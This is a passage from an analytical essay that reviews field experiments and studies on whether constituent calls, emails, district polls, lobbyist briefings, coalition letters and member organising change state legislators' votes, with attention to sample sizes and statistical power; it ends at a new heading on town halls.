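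There are reasons to doubt that researchers have left many trials unpublished. Such a trial needs a partner organisation and a suitable bill, and a researcher who has secured both is unlikely to abandon the results lightly. Journals sometimes publish null results about influence on legislators, as they did with Camp and colleagues' four experiments with lobbyists. The Michigan estimate was also about 12 points in both the early abstract and the published article, so review did not inflate it. Campaign organisations, however, can run their own tests and have little reason to publicise one in which their calls had no effect.

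### Are effects this large plausible?

A 12-point effect from a few dozen phone calls looks surprising, because other research suggests that the opinion of a whole district has only a modest influence on how legislators vote. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in 10 states with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology mainly explained their votes, and their constituents' opinion was secondary.

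However, people often feel strongly about laws that end up in a referendum, and legislators are likely to have firm views on them too. A member might have had no settled view on Michigan's anti-bullying bill, and a small push has more effect on someone who is close to undecided. Legislators may also not know what their district thinks until people call, in which case the calls could matter more than the opinion behind them.

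A more general objection is the piranha problem, as statisticians call it, which Camp and colleagues raise to explain their own null results. Researchers have credited lobbying, party whips, media coverage and public pressure with influencing legislators, but these can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes. Eight separate influences that each added 12 points would move a legislator from certain opposition to almost certain support, leaving little room for party or conviction. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time, including phone calls from constituents. If so, the Michigan result may be accurate for that bill but a poor predictor of how calls affect votes on other bills.

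Each of Bergan's trials concerned a single issue, and the standard error does not account for how the effect of calls varies from bill to bill. If calls add 20 points on one bill in four and nothing on the other three, the average effect is 5 points, but a trial on the bill where calls work would show an effect of 20 points. Adding more legislators to that trial would not correct the error, but running trials on more bills would.

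Both campaigns probably benefited from asking for a yes vote on a protection that few people oppose in principle, for workers in one case and schoolchildren in the other. No trial has tested calls against a bill, or calls from both sides at once. In Michigan at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, but Bergan and Cole mention no rival phone campaign and report little campaigning of any other kind. On a more contested bill, an office may get 40 calls from each side. If calls work by showing which side constituents are on, the two sets would largely cancel out, but if they work by getting the office to look into the bill, both sets would move the legislator toward whichever position the office's own enquiries support.

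Bergan has acknowledged much of this. The abstract of the Michigan paper describes the estimates as "internally and externally valid", meaning that they are right about this bill and should also hold elsewhere. The argument that they should hold elsewhere is that real voters spoke to real legislators about a bill that was going to a vote, which no questionnaire can reproduce. But in a later summary for general readers, Bergan advised caution because there are so few experiments on advocacy. The bill got little publicity and the parties had no clear positions on it, so Bergan would expect smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues.

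The bill may have been less obscure than that account implies, at least in the senate, where Bergan and Cole think press coverage of the earlier version could have influenced votes. If the coverage had already moved most senators to yes, the calls would have had fewer people left to persuade there, and 12 points would underestimate the effect of calls on a truly obscure bill. Bergan proposes that citizen groups and researchers run many more trials, as election campaigners have done since the late 1990s with doorstep canvassing and phone calls to voters.

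### How many messages does it take?

Bergan's trials suggest that surprisingly few contacts can influence a legislator's vote, about three emails in New Hampshire and 22 calls in Michigan. Magee concludes that even small numbers of contacts can have a big impact. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the effect in Michigan was slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the other two, though the difference was not statistically significant.

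The evidence against a gain from more calls is weaker than it sounds because comparing groups uses only part of the sample. If each group had about 37 legislators, the standard error of the difference between the 22-call and 65-call groups would be about 8 points. If every call added the same amount, a 12-point effect from an average of 40 calls would mean 0.3 points per call, or about 7 points from 22 calls and 20 points from 65. That 13-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The result therefore makes a steady gain per call unlikely, especially as the 65-call group did slightly worse, but a smaller gain remains possible.

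Bergan attributes the flat response to state legislators seldom hearing from constituents except on a few prominent issues, which makes even a handful of calls unusual. For a legislator expecting no calls, the first few show that someone cares, and the fortieth adds almost nothing. Another possibility is that a few scripted calls are enough to show that an organisation is running a campaign and will notice how the member votes. Either would produce the same flat response, and the Michigan data can't distinguish between them.

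In Cluverius's survey of state legislators, a higher volume of lobbying messages made no difference to their responses on high-salience issues and had a negative effect on low-salience ones. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes, but these are consistent with the Michigan result that sending more messages doesn't help, and they raise the possibility that it hurts. The survey experiment with congressional staff by Henderson and colleagues also pointed to diminishing returns.

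Michigan's 22 calls and New Hampshire's three emails don't define a common rate of contacts per person that a campaigner could apply to a larger district, let alone to Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* points out that Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire, roughly the ratio between the two numbers. But the size of the district matters to a legislator, not the size of the state. Michigan has only 148 legislators and New Hampshire has 424, so the average Michigan legislator represents about 20 times as many people. Relative to district population, Michigan's 22 calls were only about a third of New Hampshire's three emails. A phone call also takes more effort than an email and is harder for an office to overlook.

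The two trials also don't show how many messages it takes to start changing votes. No one has run a randomized comparison of one message with three, or of three with 20. Such comparisons would help a campaign with 100 willing callers decide whether to have them all call the same five legislators or spread the calls over 50. If the first few calls to a legislator have nearly all the effect, spreading them is much better. A trial in a legislature the size of Michigan's, with four groups of 37 legislators, would reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeded about 20 points.

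## Does telling legislators what their constituents think change their votes?

The Michigan and New Hampshire trials can't show whether calls and emails worked by telling legislators what their constituents think or in some other way. An opinion poll comes closer to isolating that effect, because the people polled made no special effort to contact the legislator and no campaign is waiting to see how the member votes. If a poll of the district changes a legislator's vote, learning what constituents think can be enough, but only if the legislator didn't already know.

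### How well politicians know their districts

In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron (2018, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*) surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and state legislative candidates, roughly a fifth of those they approached. They asked what percentage of people in the district would agree with various policy statements, then compared the answers with the public's responses to nearly identical statements in a large national survey.

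| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants with jobs and no felonies | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
| Abortion always legal | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
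| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |

The differences have standard errors of about 1 point, so chance can't explain them. On every issue, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they actually were. Democrats made this mistake too, though Republicans account for much of the error. Where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

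Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others but got the overall level wrong. That error can mislead a legislator who wants to vote with the majority. On same-sex marriage, a 7-point error made a clear majority look like an even split.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found similar errors among senior congressional staff. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*. Most of them also thought the public was more conservative than it was.

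Not all later work finds a conservative tilt. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *When elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas discusses a study of unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and journalists, who overestimated how much the public agreed with them. Furnas said earlier studies had found the conservative bias among elected officials and congressional staff, so the difference may lie in whom each study asked. If politicians only projected their own opinions onto the public, Republicans would overestimate support for conservative policies, as they do, but Democrats would underestimate it. Democrats didn't, so something else must be pushing politicians' estimates to the right.

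Polls are also an imperfect standard for judging politicians. In three survey experiments, Hill and Huber gave members of the public information that legislators readily have about a bill. This changed how respondents said they would vote and made their answers less centrist. A legislator who expects support for background checks to fall once people hear the arguments may therefore be less mistaken than the table implies. Still, Broockman and Skovron asked politicians what share of people would agree with a statement, and the politicians' estimates were wrong.

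Campaigning doesn't seem to give candidates a more accurate view of what their constituents think. After the November 2012 election, Broockman and Skovron asked some candidates the same questions again and found that their answers were no more accurate, even among those who had spent more time talking to voters.

### A poll before a vote in New Mexico

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in special session to consider the governor's plans for spending a budget surplus, including a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents.

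The poll was large for a state legislature, with about 150 respondents per district if spread evenly over the 70 House districts. That gives a standard error of about 4 points in each district, so a member could distinguish 60% support from 40%, but not 52% from 48%.

Butler and Nickerson expected the effect to depend on how much constituent support the poll showed. A legislator leaning towards the rebate has no reason to change position if the poll shows strong support, but does if it shows weak support. Two legislators can therefore both respond to the information even if only one switches, so an average over all legislators understates how much it matters.

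Talk between colleagues could also have hidden part of the effect. In 2014, Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data, assuming that legislators pass information to ideologically similar colleagues, and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. He withdrew that finding in *Information Spillovers* (2017), after other researchers found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. In the corrected analysis, receiving the survey results lowered the chance of voting for the bill by an estimated 25 percentage points (95% range from a 62.5-point fall to a 17.5-point rise). Hearing about them from like-minded colleagues lowered it by an estimated 15 points (from a 32.5-point fall to a 20-point rise).

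Both ranges include zero, and Coppock concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such spillovers. The same error affected the separate estimates for districts with high and low support. The correction doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson's main finding, which doesn't depend on splitting the effect into two parts. The negative sign also fits their reasoning, since members would move away from the rebate if many had been leaning towards it and overestimating its popularity.

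However, the state senate passed the rebate bill 36 to 2, according to Vote Smart, which compiles legislators' voting records. The poll can therefore hardly have changed many senators' votes on that bill, and any effect must have come almost entirely from the House.

With 35 House members in each group and an evenly split vote, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points. An estimate would have to reach about 23 points to be statistically significant, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 33 points or more. As with Bergan's trials, a significant result from a study this small probably overstates the true effect.

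### A website that few legislators opened

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to give legislators the same kind of information on a national scale. They invited 2,346 state legislators to log in to District Pulse, a website that displayed opinion on policy issues. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) describes the first of their two experiments, which ran from October 2017 to January 2018.

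The experiment covered eight issues:

- legal status for people brought to the US illegally as children
- mandatory minimum sentences
- renewable energy
- background checks for gun sales
- the federal minimum wage
- highway funding
- a complete ban on abortion
- repeal of the Affordable Care Act

Each legislator could see polling on four of these, chosen at random. The website showed a random half of legislators estimates for their own district. The other half saw only figures for their region of the country, which are a poor guide to opinion in any one district. Both halves received the same invitation, so the researchers could compare people who logged in and saw district figures with people who logged in and saw regional ones.

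The researchers sent three rounds of emails and made one round of phone calls, and 11% of legislators logged in. The rate was 14% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans, whose errors were larger. An academic with no visible connection to the project then invited those who had logged in to take a survey, and about 22% did, for a total of 55 respondents.

The survey asked for the legislators' estimates of district opinion, their own views and how they would vote. The researchers set aside issues on which a district was nearly evenly divided when they judged whether legislators' views and votes matched it. These are the averages, with standard errors in brackets:

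| | Saw district polling on the issue | Saw regional polling on the issue | Saw no polling on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating district opinion | 17.5 points (1.6) | 15.8 points (1.5) | 17.9 points (1.3) |
| Own view matched the district majority | 79.0% (4.7) | 83.1% (3.8) | 79.2% (2.1) |
| Expected vote matched the district majority | 81.4% (4.3) | 82.6% (4.3) | 81.5% (2.1) |

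Legislators who saw their own district's figures were about as wrong about the district as those who saw nothing. Kalla reports that the largest improvement compatible with the data was 6 points, a third of the usual error. The result for votes is less conclusive. If the first and last columns are treated as independent groups, the difference in expected votes is close to zero, but the range within two standard errors is about 10 points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect on votes nearly as large as the one Bergan and Cole found in Michigan.

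Kalla found some signs that Republicans responded to the polling, but only 19 Republicans had both logged in and answered the survey.

In the second experiment, only 2.3% of legislators opened the website, and those who did were again no better at estimating opinion. If the researchers invited a similar number of people, about 50 legislators nationwide opened it. The experiment is strong evidence that legislators won't seek out polling, but it adds little about how polling affects those who see it.

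Two-thirds of the legislators in the first survey said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them. But they were among the slightly more than one in ten invited legislators who had logged in.

### Why the experiments disagree

New Mexico's legislators learned what their district thought of a proposal they were about to vote on. But District Pulse covered general issues, including some that Congress decides, such as the federal minimum wage and repeal of the Affordable Care Act. A state legislator who learns that the district favours a $12 federal minimum wage has no immediate use for the information.

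Butler and Nickerson also sent legislators the results, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to open an email, follow a link and enter a password, which greatly reduced how many saw the figures. Only 11% logged in, so a 10-point effect on those who did would move the average by about 1 point. But low readership can't explain why the legislators who did log in learned nothing, because the comparison in the table includes only them.

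Prior commitment better explains their votes. Few New Mexico legislators are likely to have built a career on a one-time rebate, whereas most state legislators had taken sides on abortion, guns and the Affordable Care Act long before 2017. In Matsusaka's study of laws that went to a referendum, legislators whose ideology conflicted with their constituents' preferences voted with their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to vote with their constituents than those in safe ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would follow opinion if they knew what it was.

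Commitment doesn't explain why the legislators failed to learn the numbers. A firm opponent of background checks can still remember that 80% of the district wants them. The survey began at least two weeks after the last invitation, so the legislators may have glanced at the page and forgotten it. They may also have doubted the figures. New Mexico's legislators could read what people in their own district had said, but a national survey has only a handful of respondents in most state legislative districts, so the researchers estimated district opinion with a statistical model based on residents' characteristics, such as education and race. However, Kalla and Porter tested the website on current and former legislators beforehand, and none of the legislators they invited wrote back to question its credibility.

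Another possibility, Kalla suggests, is that legislators care less about the views of the whole district than about those of the people who matter most to their re-election. A legislator who worries mainly about primary voters and local donors would learn little of use from a district average.

Polling also had less room to bring votes into line with district opinion. About 80% of the legislators' expected votes already matched the majority in their district, partly because the list included very popular policies such as background checks and highway funding.

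Correcting politicians' beliefs has had mixed results in other experiments. Adam Thal, another guest on the Niskanen Center podcast, found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, and that correcting them didn't change their opinions. Druckman, Kang and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, did change legislators' attitudes by correcting their beliefs about the other party's supporters. Legislators may find it easier to drop a suspicion about their opponents than a policy they have campaigned on. Soontjens and Sevenans (2022) concluded from a survey experiment with Belgian members of parliament that electoral incentives make politicians respond to voters' preferences. Neither the Belgian experiment nor Druckman and colleagues' measured real votes.

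Butler and Nickerson's trial is still the only one of these to do that, and it covered one bill in one state. Polling can probably move votes when legislators have no settled position and receive the figures shortly before the vote. To learn which of these conditions matters, researchers could send district results directly to legislators before a vote on a prominent, divisive bill. If votes didn't change, the most likely reason would be that legislators had already taken a position.

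### Letters and calls as a sample of opinion

Legislators get letters and calls from constituents, but seldom a poll of 150 randomly chosen ones. Staff may tally the letters and calls as if they were a poll, although they come only from people who chose to make contact. Broockman and Skovron found that in 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office to express an opinion. The gap was still there in 2012 but hadn't existed in earlier decades. Republicans were especially likely to contact Republican politicians.

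Suppose a district has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and all the Republicans oppose a bill that all the Democrats support. If 10% of Democrats write in, so will about 14% of Republicans, and 58% of the mail will be against the bill. A legislator who assumed the mail was representative would overestimate opposition by 8 points, about the size of the error on same-sex marriage.

The error on background checks is too large to explain this way. For a public that is 84% in favour to look 48% in favour in the mail, each opponent would have to be nearly six times as likely to write as each supporter. That is possible on guns, where conservative groups are unusually well organised. But it means the bias depends on who cares enough to write about each issue, so a legislator can't correct for it with one rule for all mail.

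Broockman and Skovron found suggestive evidence that contact causes some of the misperception. Politicians tended to overestimate their constituents' conservatism more where the partisan imbalance in contact was larger. In earlier periods, when Republicans and Democrats took part more equally, politicians didn't show the same conservative bias. Broockman and Skovron thought the bias could shrink or reverse, for example because of the protests that followed Donald Trump's election.

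However, in an article for general readers, *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, Pilet and colleagues report that right-wing citizens in four countries outside the United States were no more politically active than left-wing ones. Politicians there still overestimated how conservative voters were. Contact may therefore add to the misperception in the United States without being its main cause.

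Whatever its cause, the bias affects how to interpret the trials of calls and emails. The Michigan campaign's calls all favoured the anti-bullying bill, so a legislator who treated them as a sample of district opinion would have concluded that the whole district supported it. Butler and Nickerson's poll could move a member in either direction, depending on district opinion, but a campaign's calls push every member the same way. Calls that work therefore bring legislators closer to their constituents when most of the district agrees with the campaign, and further from them when the campaign represents a minority.

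Legislators may discount calls they know a campaign produced, and they may also discount constituents they disagree with. A campaign that speaks for most of the district could address the first problem by sending a local poll along with its calls, so that the office learns both how many people agree and that some of them care. None of these trials gave legislators both a poll and calls, so nobody knows whether the combination would change more votes than either alone.

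## Do meetings and local advocacy groups achieve more than individual messages?

Besides passing on supporters' calls or commissioning local polls, an advocacy group can send someone who knows the subject to meet a legislator, or get other organisations to sign a letter. Its members can also visit the capitol for a day or attend a legislator's public meetings. Congressional staff rate visits and local events well above form messages, so one might expect this kind of contact to change more votes.

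No trial appears to have compared a meeting with a phone call on the same bill, so the two can only be compared across separate studies. Most of the randomised studies tested lobbyists rather than constituents.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

Between March 2016 and March 2018, Camp and colleagues worked with three lobbyists who gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about pending measures, such as what the law already provided, what a measure would cost and whom it would help. The table gives the share of legislators who publicly supported a measure with and without that information. The last column adjusts for some measures being more popular than others.

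| Lobbyist | What the legislators received | Sign of support | Without it | With it | Intent-to-treat effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, March 2016 | Face-to-face briefing on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College's in-house lobbyist, May 2016 | One-page report by email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| The same lobbyist, January 2017 | One-page report by email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
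| President of a colleges' trade association, March 2018 | Email with economic forecasts | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The citizen advocate was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in a Southern state legislature. He still went to its caucus meetings and interviewed its members on a public-access television show. Camp and colleagues included 81 of the 99 members of the lower house. They randomly assigned 24 members to the advocate and 29 to a staffer from the legislature's veterans' caucus, an informal bipartisan group. For each of these members, they randomly chose four of 16 veterans' bills, which the advocate or staffer explained in the member's office.

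All 16 bills helped veterans, but supporting them had drawbacks. One cut state income tax for disabled veterans, which reduced state revenue. Business groups opposed another, which encouraged employers to give veterans paid time off on Veterans Day.

The range within two standard errors of the advocate's estimate runs from a fall of about 5 points to a gain of 3. If that range is right, his meetings can't have done nearly as much as the Michigan phone calls appeared to do. The standard error of 2.1 points may be too small, though, since a simple calculation from the raw percentages gives about 3.7. Part of the difference is justified, because the researchers compared support for the same bill, which removes a lot of noise. But methods that allow for several observations per legislator can also understate the error when a lobbyist has briefed only 24 people. With an error of 3.7 points, the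 range would extend to a gain of about 6.

Compared with professional lobbyists, the advocate was an ordinary citizen, but he wasn't acting as a constituent. He could have lived in very few of the 24 members' districts, and he brought them facts about the bills, not information about what their voters wanted. His meetings are evidence about whether a committed layperson can persuade legislators with good information. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a veteran visiting their own representative and describing a year's wait for treatment.

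The three later experiments took place in a Northern state whose legislators have high salaries and meet all year. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked all of the 200 or so legislators in the study to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, graduate student aid and building grants for private colleges. Each legislator also received a one-page report on one of the two items, chosen at random. The comparison therefore measures what the report adds to a request, not the effect of the request itself.

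A tweet mattered to the lobbyist, who told the researchers it would be a "win" to show his superiors, but hardly anyone tweeted. The percentages in the table correspond to six tweets without the report and three with it in 2016, then seven and five in 2017. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the 2016 experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 4 points, which would have more than doubled the rate of tweeting. It would almost certainly have missed an increase of a third.

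In 2018 the trade association's president contacted 96 legislators and did not contact another 100, which solved the problem of the shared request. But none of the 196 tweeted. The standard error is zero because the outcome did not vary, not because the estimate is precise. With no tweets from the 96 legislators contacted, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Sending the report twice didn't appear to help either. The 2016 and 2017 experiments covered the same two budget items and mostly the same people, so Camp and colleagues could compare legislators who got the report in both years with those who never got it. The first group supported the items 1.2% of the time and the second 2.4%, but each figure represents only one or two tweets, so the comparison is inconclusive.

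Several offices answered the lobbyists' emails with form letters about the importance of education, and one legislator replied personally, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Counting tweets would not capture that conversation, which may have been worth more to the college than a tweet.

Together, these results are decent evidence that one more fact sheet doesn't produce public endorsements once a bill's contents are largely settled. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when members are drafting a bill or deciding which bills to take up. Their 2016 meetings are the only ones of the four that resemble what a local campaigner does in person, and they involved only one man and 24 legislators.

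### Why a staffer might succeed where an advocate fails

The caucus staffer in the veterans' experiment gave legislators the same information as the advocate. Members assigned to the staffer cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on the staffer's list, compared with 16.3% of bills that nobody explained. Most of that 10-point gap was due to chance, because random assignment gave the staffer a disproportionate share of two bills that were popular regardless. Adjusting for each bill's popularity reduced the estimated effect to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

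Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the information influenced legislators when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. Their experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. The staffer's effect is 1.3 standard errors from zero. The gap between the staffer's and the advocate's effects is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain it.

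The better evidence for the staffer's influence comes from an experiment in the same legislature the year before. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working as the veterans' caucus's intern and briefing 76 legislators individually over a month on randomly chosen bills. Members ordinarily cosponsored nearly 10% of veterans' bills, and the briefings raised that rate by about 60%, or about 5 percentage points.

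One of the bills contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings on it were negative. Members who heard about the error became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This suggests that members were using the information, since politeness to an intern would not explain why they reacted in opposite ways to good and bad news. The briefings had the most effect on members whose ideology already inclined them towards a bill, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that information helps allies act and rarely converts opponents.

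Legislators also had unusually little information about veterans' policy. The state had 579 registered lobbyists representing 737 groups, and none of them represented veterans. After the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. A clear summary fills a gap in those conditions, and groups that brief legislators on other unfamiliar subjects, such as AI safety campaigners, may hope to do the same. But the citizen advocate's briefings, in the same legislature and on the same subject, made no detectable difference. He may have lacked the staffer's reputation for neutrality.

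Zelizer also found that legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague responded nearly 80% as strongly as the colleague did, though only on bills that reached the floor, where everyone would have to vote. If that is right, a group that gets only a few meetings may still reach more members than it meets. Camp and colleagues may also have underestimated the effects in their veterans' experiment, because some members they counted as unbriefed could have heard about the bills from an officemate.

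### Does it matter where the meeting takes place?

An experiment in California suggests that the setting of a meeting can matter more than the message. According to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' summary for general readers, a lobbying firm randomly divided all the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet at the capitol and another to meet at a local restaurant, and it left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and to say so on social media.

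Legislators whom the lobbyist met socially expressed support over 25 percentage points more often than either of the other groups. The effect was strongest among those who had already taken positions close to the interest group's. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the experiment, proposes that officials are more receptive to a lobbyist's message in a social setting. The researchers add that asking a legislator to give up time in the office signals that the request is important.

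Camp and colleagues report a 12-point effect from the same experiment. The two figures would be consistent if 12 points is the effect of being invited to a meeting, 25 points is the effect of meeting, and about half of those invited accepted. But Good Authority's article describes the acceptance rate as "quite high", so this may not fully explain the difference.

California has 120 legislators, which leaves about 40 in each group, so a 12-point difference is about five legislators. The standard error would be somewhere between 5 and 8 points, depending on how many members would have posted anyway, so this estimate is about as fragile as those from the trials of calls and emails. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, was also a partner at K Street Consulting, and lobbyists have an interest in showing that lobbying works.

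The result from the capitol is more useful to constituents because it covers office meetings, the kind they normally get. Those meetings did no better than no contact, which agrees with the citizen advocate's result. As the researchers point out, few constituents can take a legislator to dinner, and donors can get a meeting of any kind more easily. A local group might manage something similar to a dinner by inviting a member to visit a school or a clinic, where nobody is waiting for the next appointment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

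### Letters from local groups

Many groups can't afford a lobbyist, but in California they can write to the committee considering a bill. The committee's analysis lists the organisations for and against the bill, so members can see who is on each side. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) collected these lists for 1,914 state Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on subjects that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. About 5,700 organisations had written letters. Citizen groups wrote the most, while businesses and trade groups did most of the lobbying. The researchers left out letters from individuals, who rarely wrote.

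They suspected that a varied list of supporters would impress a committee more than a long list of similar ones, so they scored each bill on both variety and number of supporters. To measure variety, they sorted organisations into types, such as environmental citizen groups or farm businesses, and calculated an "effective number" of types, which is 1 divided by the sum of the types' squared shares. If one type sends six of ten letters and four other types send one each, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5, rather than 5, because one type dominates.

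A bill's score is the natural logarithm of one plus the effective number of types, multiplied by the square root of one plus the number of supporters who weren't frequent lobbyists. A bill exempting small poultry farmers from inspections had 23 letters from an effective 3.2 types, and scored 1.43 × 4.90, or about 7. A bill on energy efficiency in poor households also scored about 7, with 51 supporters but only 1.6 effective types.

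Bills that scored 0 had an estimated 52% chance of getting through committee, and bills that scored 7 had an 84% chance, with the other measured factors held at their averages. The gap was wider, from 42% to 86%, when no frequent lobbyist had written in support, and it disappeared when ten or more had. This pattern would fit the idea that small groups matter most when large ones haven't already expressed support.

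But the design can't show that the letters caused any of it. A bill that nearly everyone likes will attract letters from all sorts of groups and will also pass. So will a bill whose author has spent months negotiating away objections, and a well-organised author may ask friendly groups to write. A bill that dies early has less time to collect letters. The researchers controlled for the author's party and position, the date of introduction, the amount of lobbying and recent droughts, but not for letters against the bill. They also didn't know which side each lobbyist was on.

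In one of their own checks, they measured the variety of supporters alone and controlled separately for the number of letters. Going from low to high variety raised the predicted chance of passing from 40% to over 99%, which is implausibly large for the effect of a list of supporters. Varied lists probably tend to accompany bills that were going to pass anyway. There are exceptions in both directions, including a proposed pilot programme to supply organic food to schools, which drew 138 letters of support and still failed in committee.

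The outcome is also a committee's decision about a bill, not a legislator's position. A varied list of supporters might lead a committee chair to schedule a vote on a bill that members were already ready to vote for. That would help a campaign by changing the committee's agenda, not its members' positions.

### Groups that share the district's opinion

A Swiss study by Giger and Klüver (2016) suggests that whether a group conveys the district's views to legislators or leads them away from those views depends on the kind of group. According to Serlin and You's summary in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (2025), the study compared members of parliament's votes with referendum results. Members lobbied by "sectional" groups, such as an association of chemical companies, were more likely to vote against the majority of their constituents, while members lobbied by "cause" groups, such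 as environmentalists, were less likely to.

This is also a correlation. Cause groups may seek out members who already vote with their constituents. Giger and Klüver also had no record of what each group wanted on each vote, so they could not check whether a group and the district wanted the same outcome.

Serlin and You offer another explanation, which is that groups in their American data lobby members from centrist districts more heavily. In a district split 51 to 49, a member can easily vote against the majority without being out of touch, so lobbied members would appear to follow their constituents less even if lobbying did nothing. That might explain the result on sectional groups, but it is harder to see how it explains the opposite result on cause groups, unless those groups concentrate on a different sort of district.

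Serlin and You's own study covers lobbying of the US Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. They inferred which members each group lobbied from the campaign contributions of the lobbyists it hired, because American groups don't have to disclose this. They found that members from more conservative districts hear from more conservative groups. The same held when they looked only at shifts in opinion caused by changes in who lived in a district, which lobbyists can't bring about. That is fairly good evidence that district opinion affects who lobbies a member.

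The evidence that lobbying affects votes is weaker, and the estimated effects are small. In Serlin and You's October 2025 draft, doubling the number of groups that lobby a member for a health bill is associated with a rise of about 1.3 percentage points in the chance of a yes vote. The rise is about 0.6 points for environmental bills, and the estimate for immigration bills can't be distinguished from zero. These estimates are causal only if, among members with similar ideology, groups don't target those who already favour the bill. Groups do tend to lobby allies, so the true effects may be even smaller.

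The October draft concluded that lobbying strengthens the link between members' votes and their districts' opinions. The December draft concludes only that lobbying doesn't systematically distort that link. This is a fairer summary, because the estimated change in the link was less than a tenth of 1%. A volunteer group with no paid lobbyist wouldn't appear in these data.

In an experiment with elected politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands, Rasmussen and Otjes (2024) found that public opinion strongly influenced how the politicians said they would vote, according to Serlin and You. Interest groups only reinforced the views of those who already agreed with them. Random assignment means that the information caused the difference in the answers, but the experiment measured intended votes, not actual ones. If the result holds for actual votes, a local group would do better to show that the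 district agrees with it than to stress its own position.

### Organising members and bringing them to the capitol

Some advocacy groups put most of their effort into their own members. They hold regular meetings, train volunteers to lead and build friendships that keep people involved after a campaign ends. Hahrie Han, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has run some of the few field experiments on how groups do this. In a 2009 article, Han tested whether people respond better to an appeal when the person asking reveals something about themselves. The idea, as Magee explains it, is that people take such a disclosure as a sign of being liked and tend to like the other person in return.

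A later experiment, published in 2016, involved 3,750 members of an advocacy group. The group asked them to sign a petition, recruit other people and attend meetings. Random assignment in these studies can show what gets members to act, but Han did not measure whether their activity changed a legislator's position.

The case that organising influences legislators is therefore incomplete, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Miler found that members of Congress were more likely to think of groups that contacted them regularly, and a group needs committed volunteers to keep calling every month for years. An office that knows a local organiser may also ring that person when a bill comes up. But this kind of evidence can't separate cause from selection, and a relationship that takes three years to build is very hard to study in a randomised trial.

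A lobby day, on which a group brings its members to meet legislators at the capitol, would be much easier to test. A group with 60 volunteers could randomly choose which legislators to visit this year and which to visit next year. There seems to be no published trial of this kind. The closest thing is an unplanned overlap in Camp and colleagues' 2018 experiment. While the trade association's president was emailing legislators, the association held an "Advocacy Day" at which dozens of colleges met legislators about the same student aid programme.

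The absence of tweets that year is discouraging if the colleges wanted tweets, but the Advocacy Day wasn't randomly assigned, so there was no comparison group. The event may also have made the emails redundant, since legislators who had just met people from a college had little to learn from its president's forecasts.

### Do town halls move the legislator or the audience?

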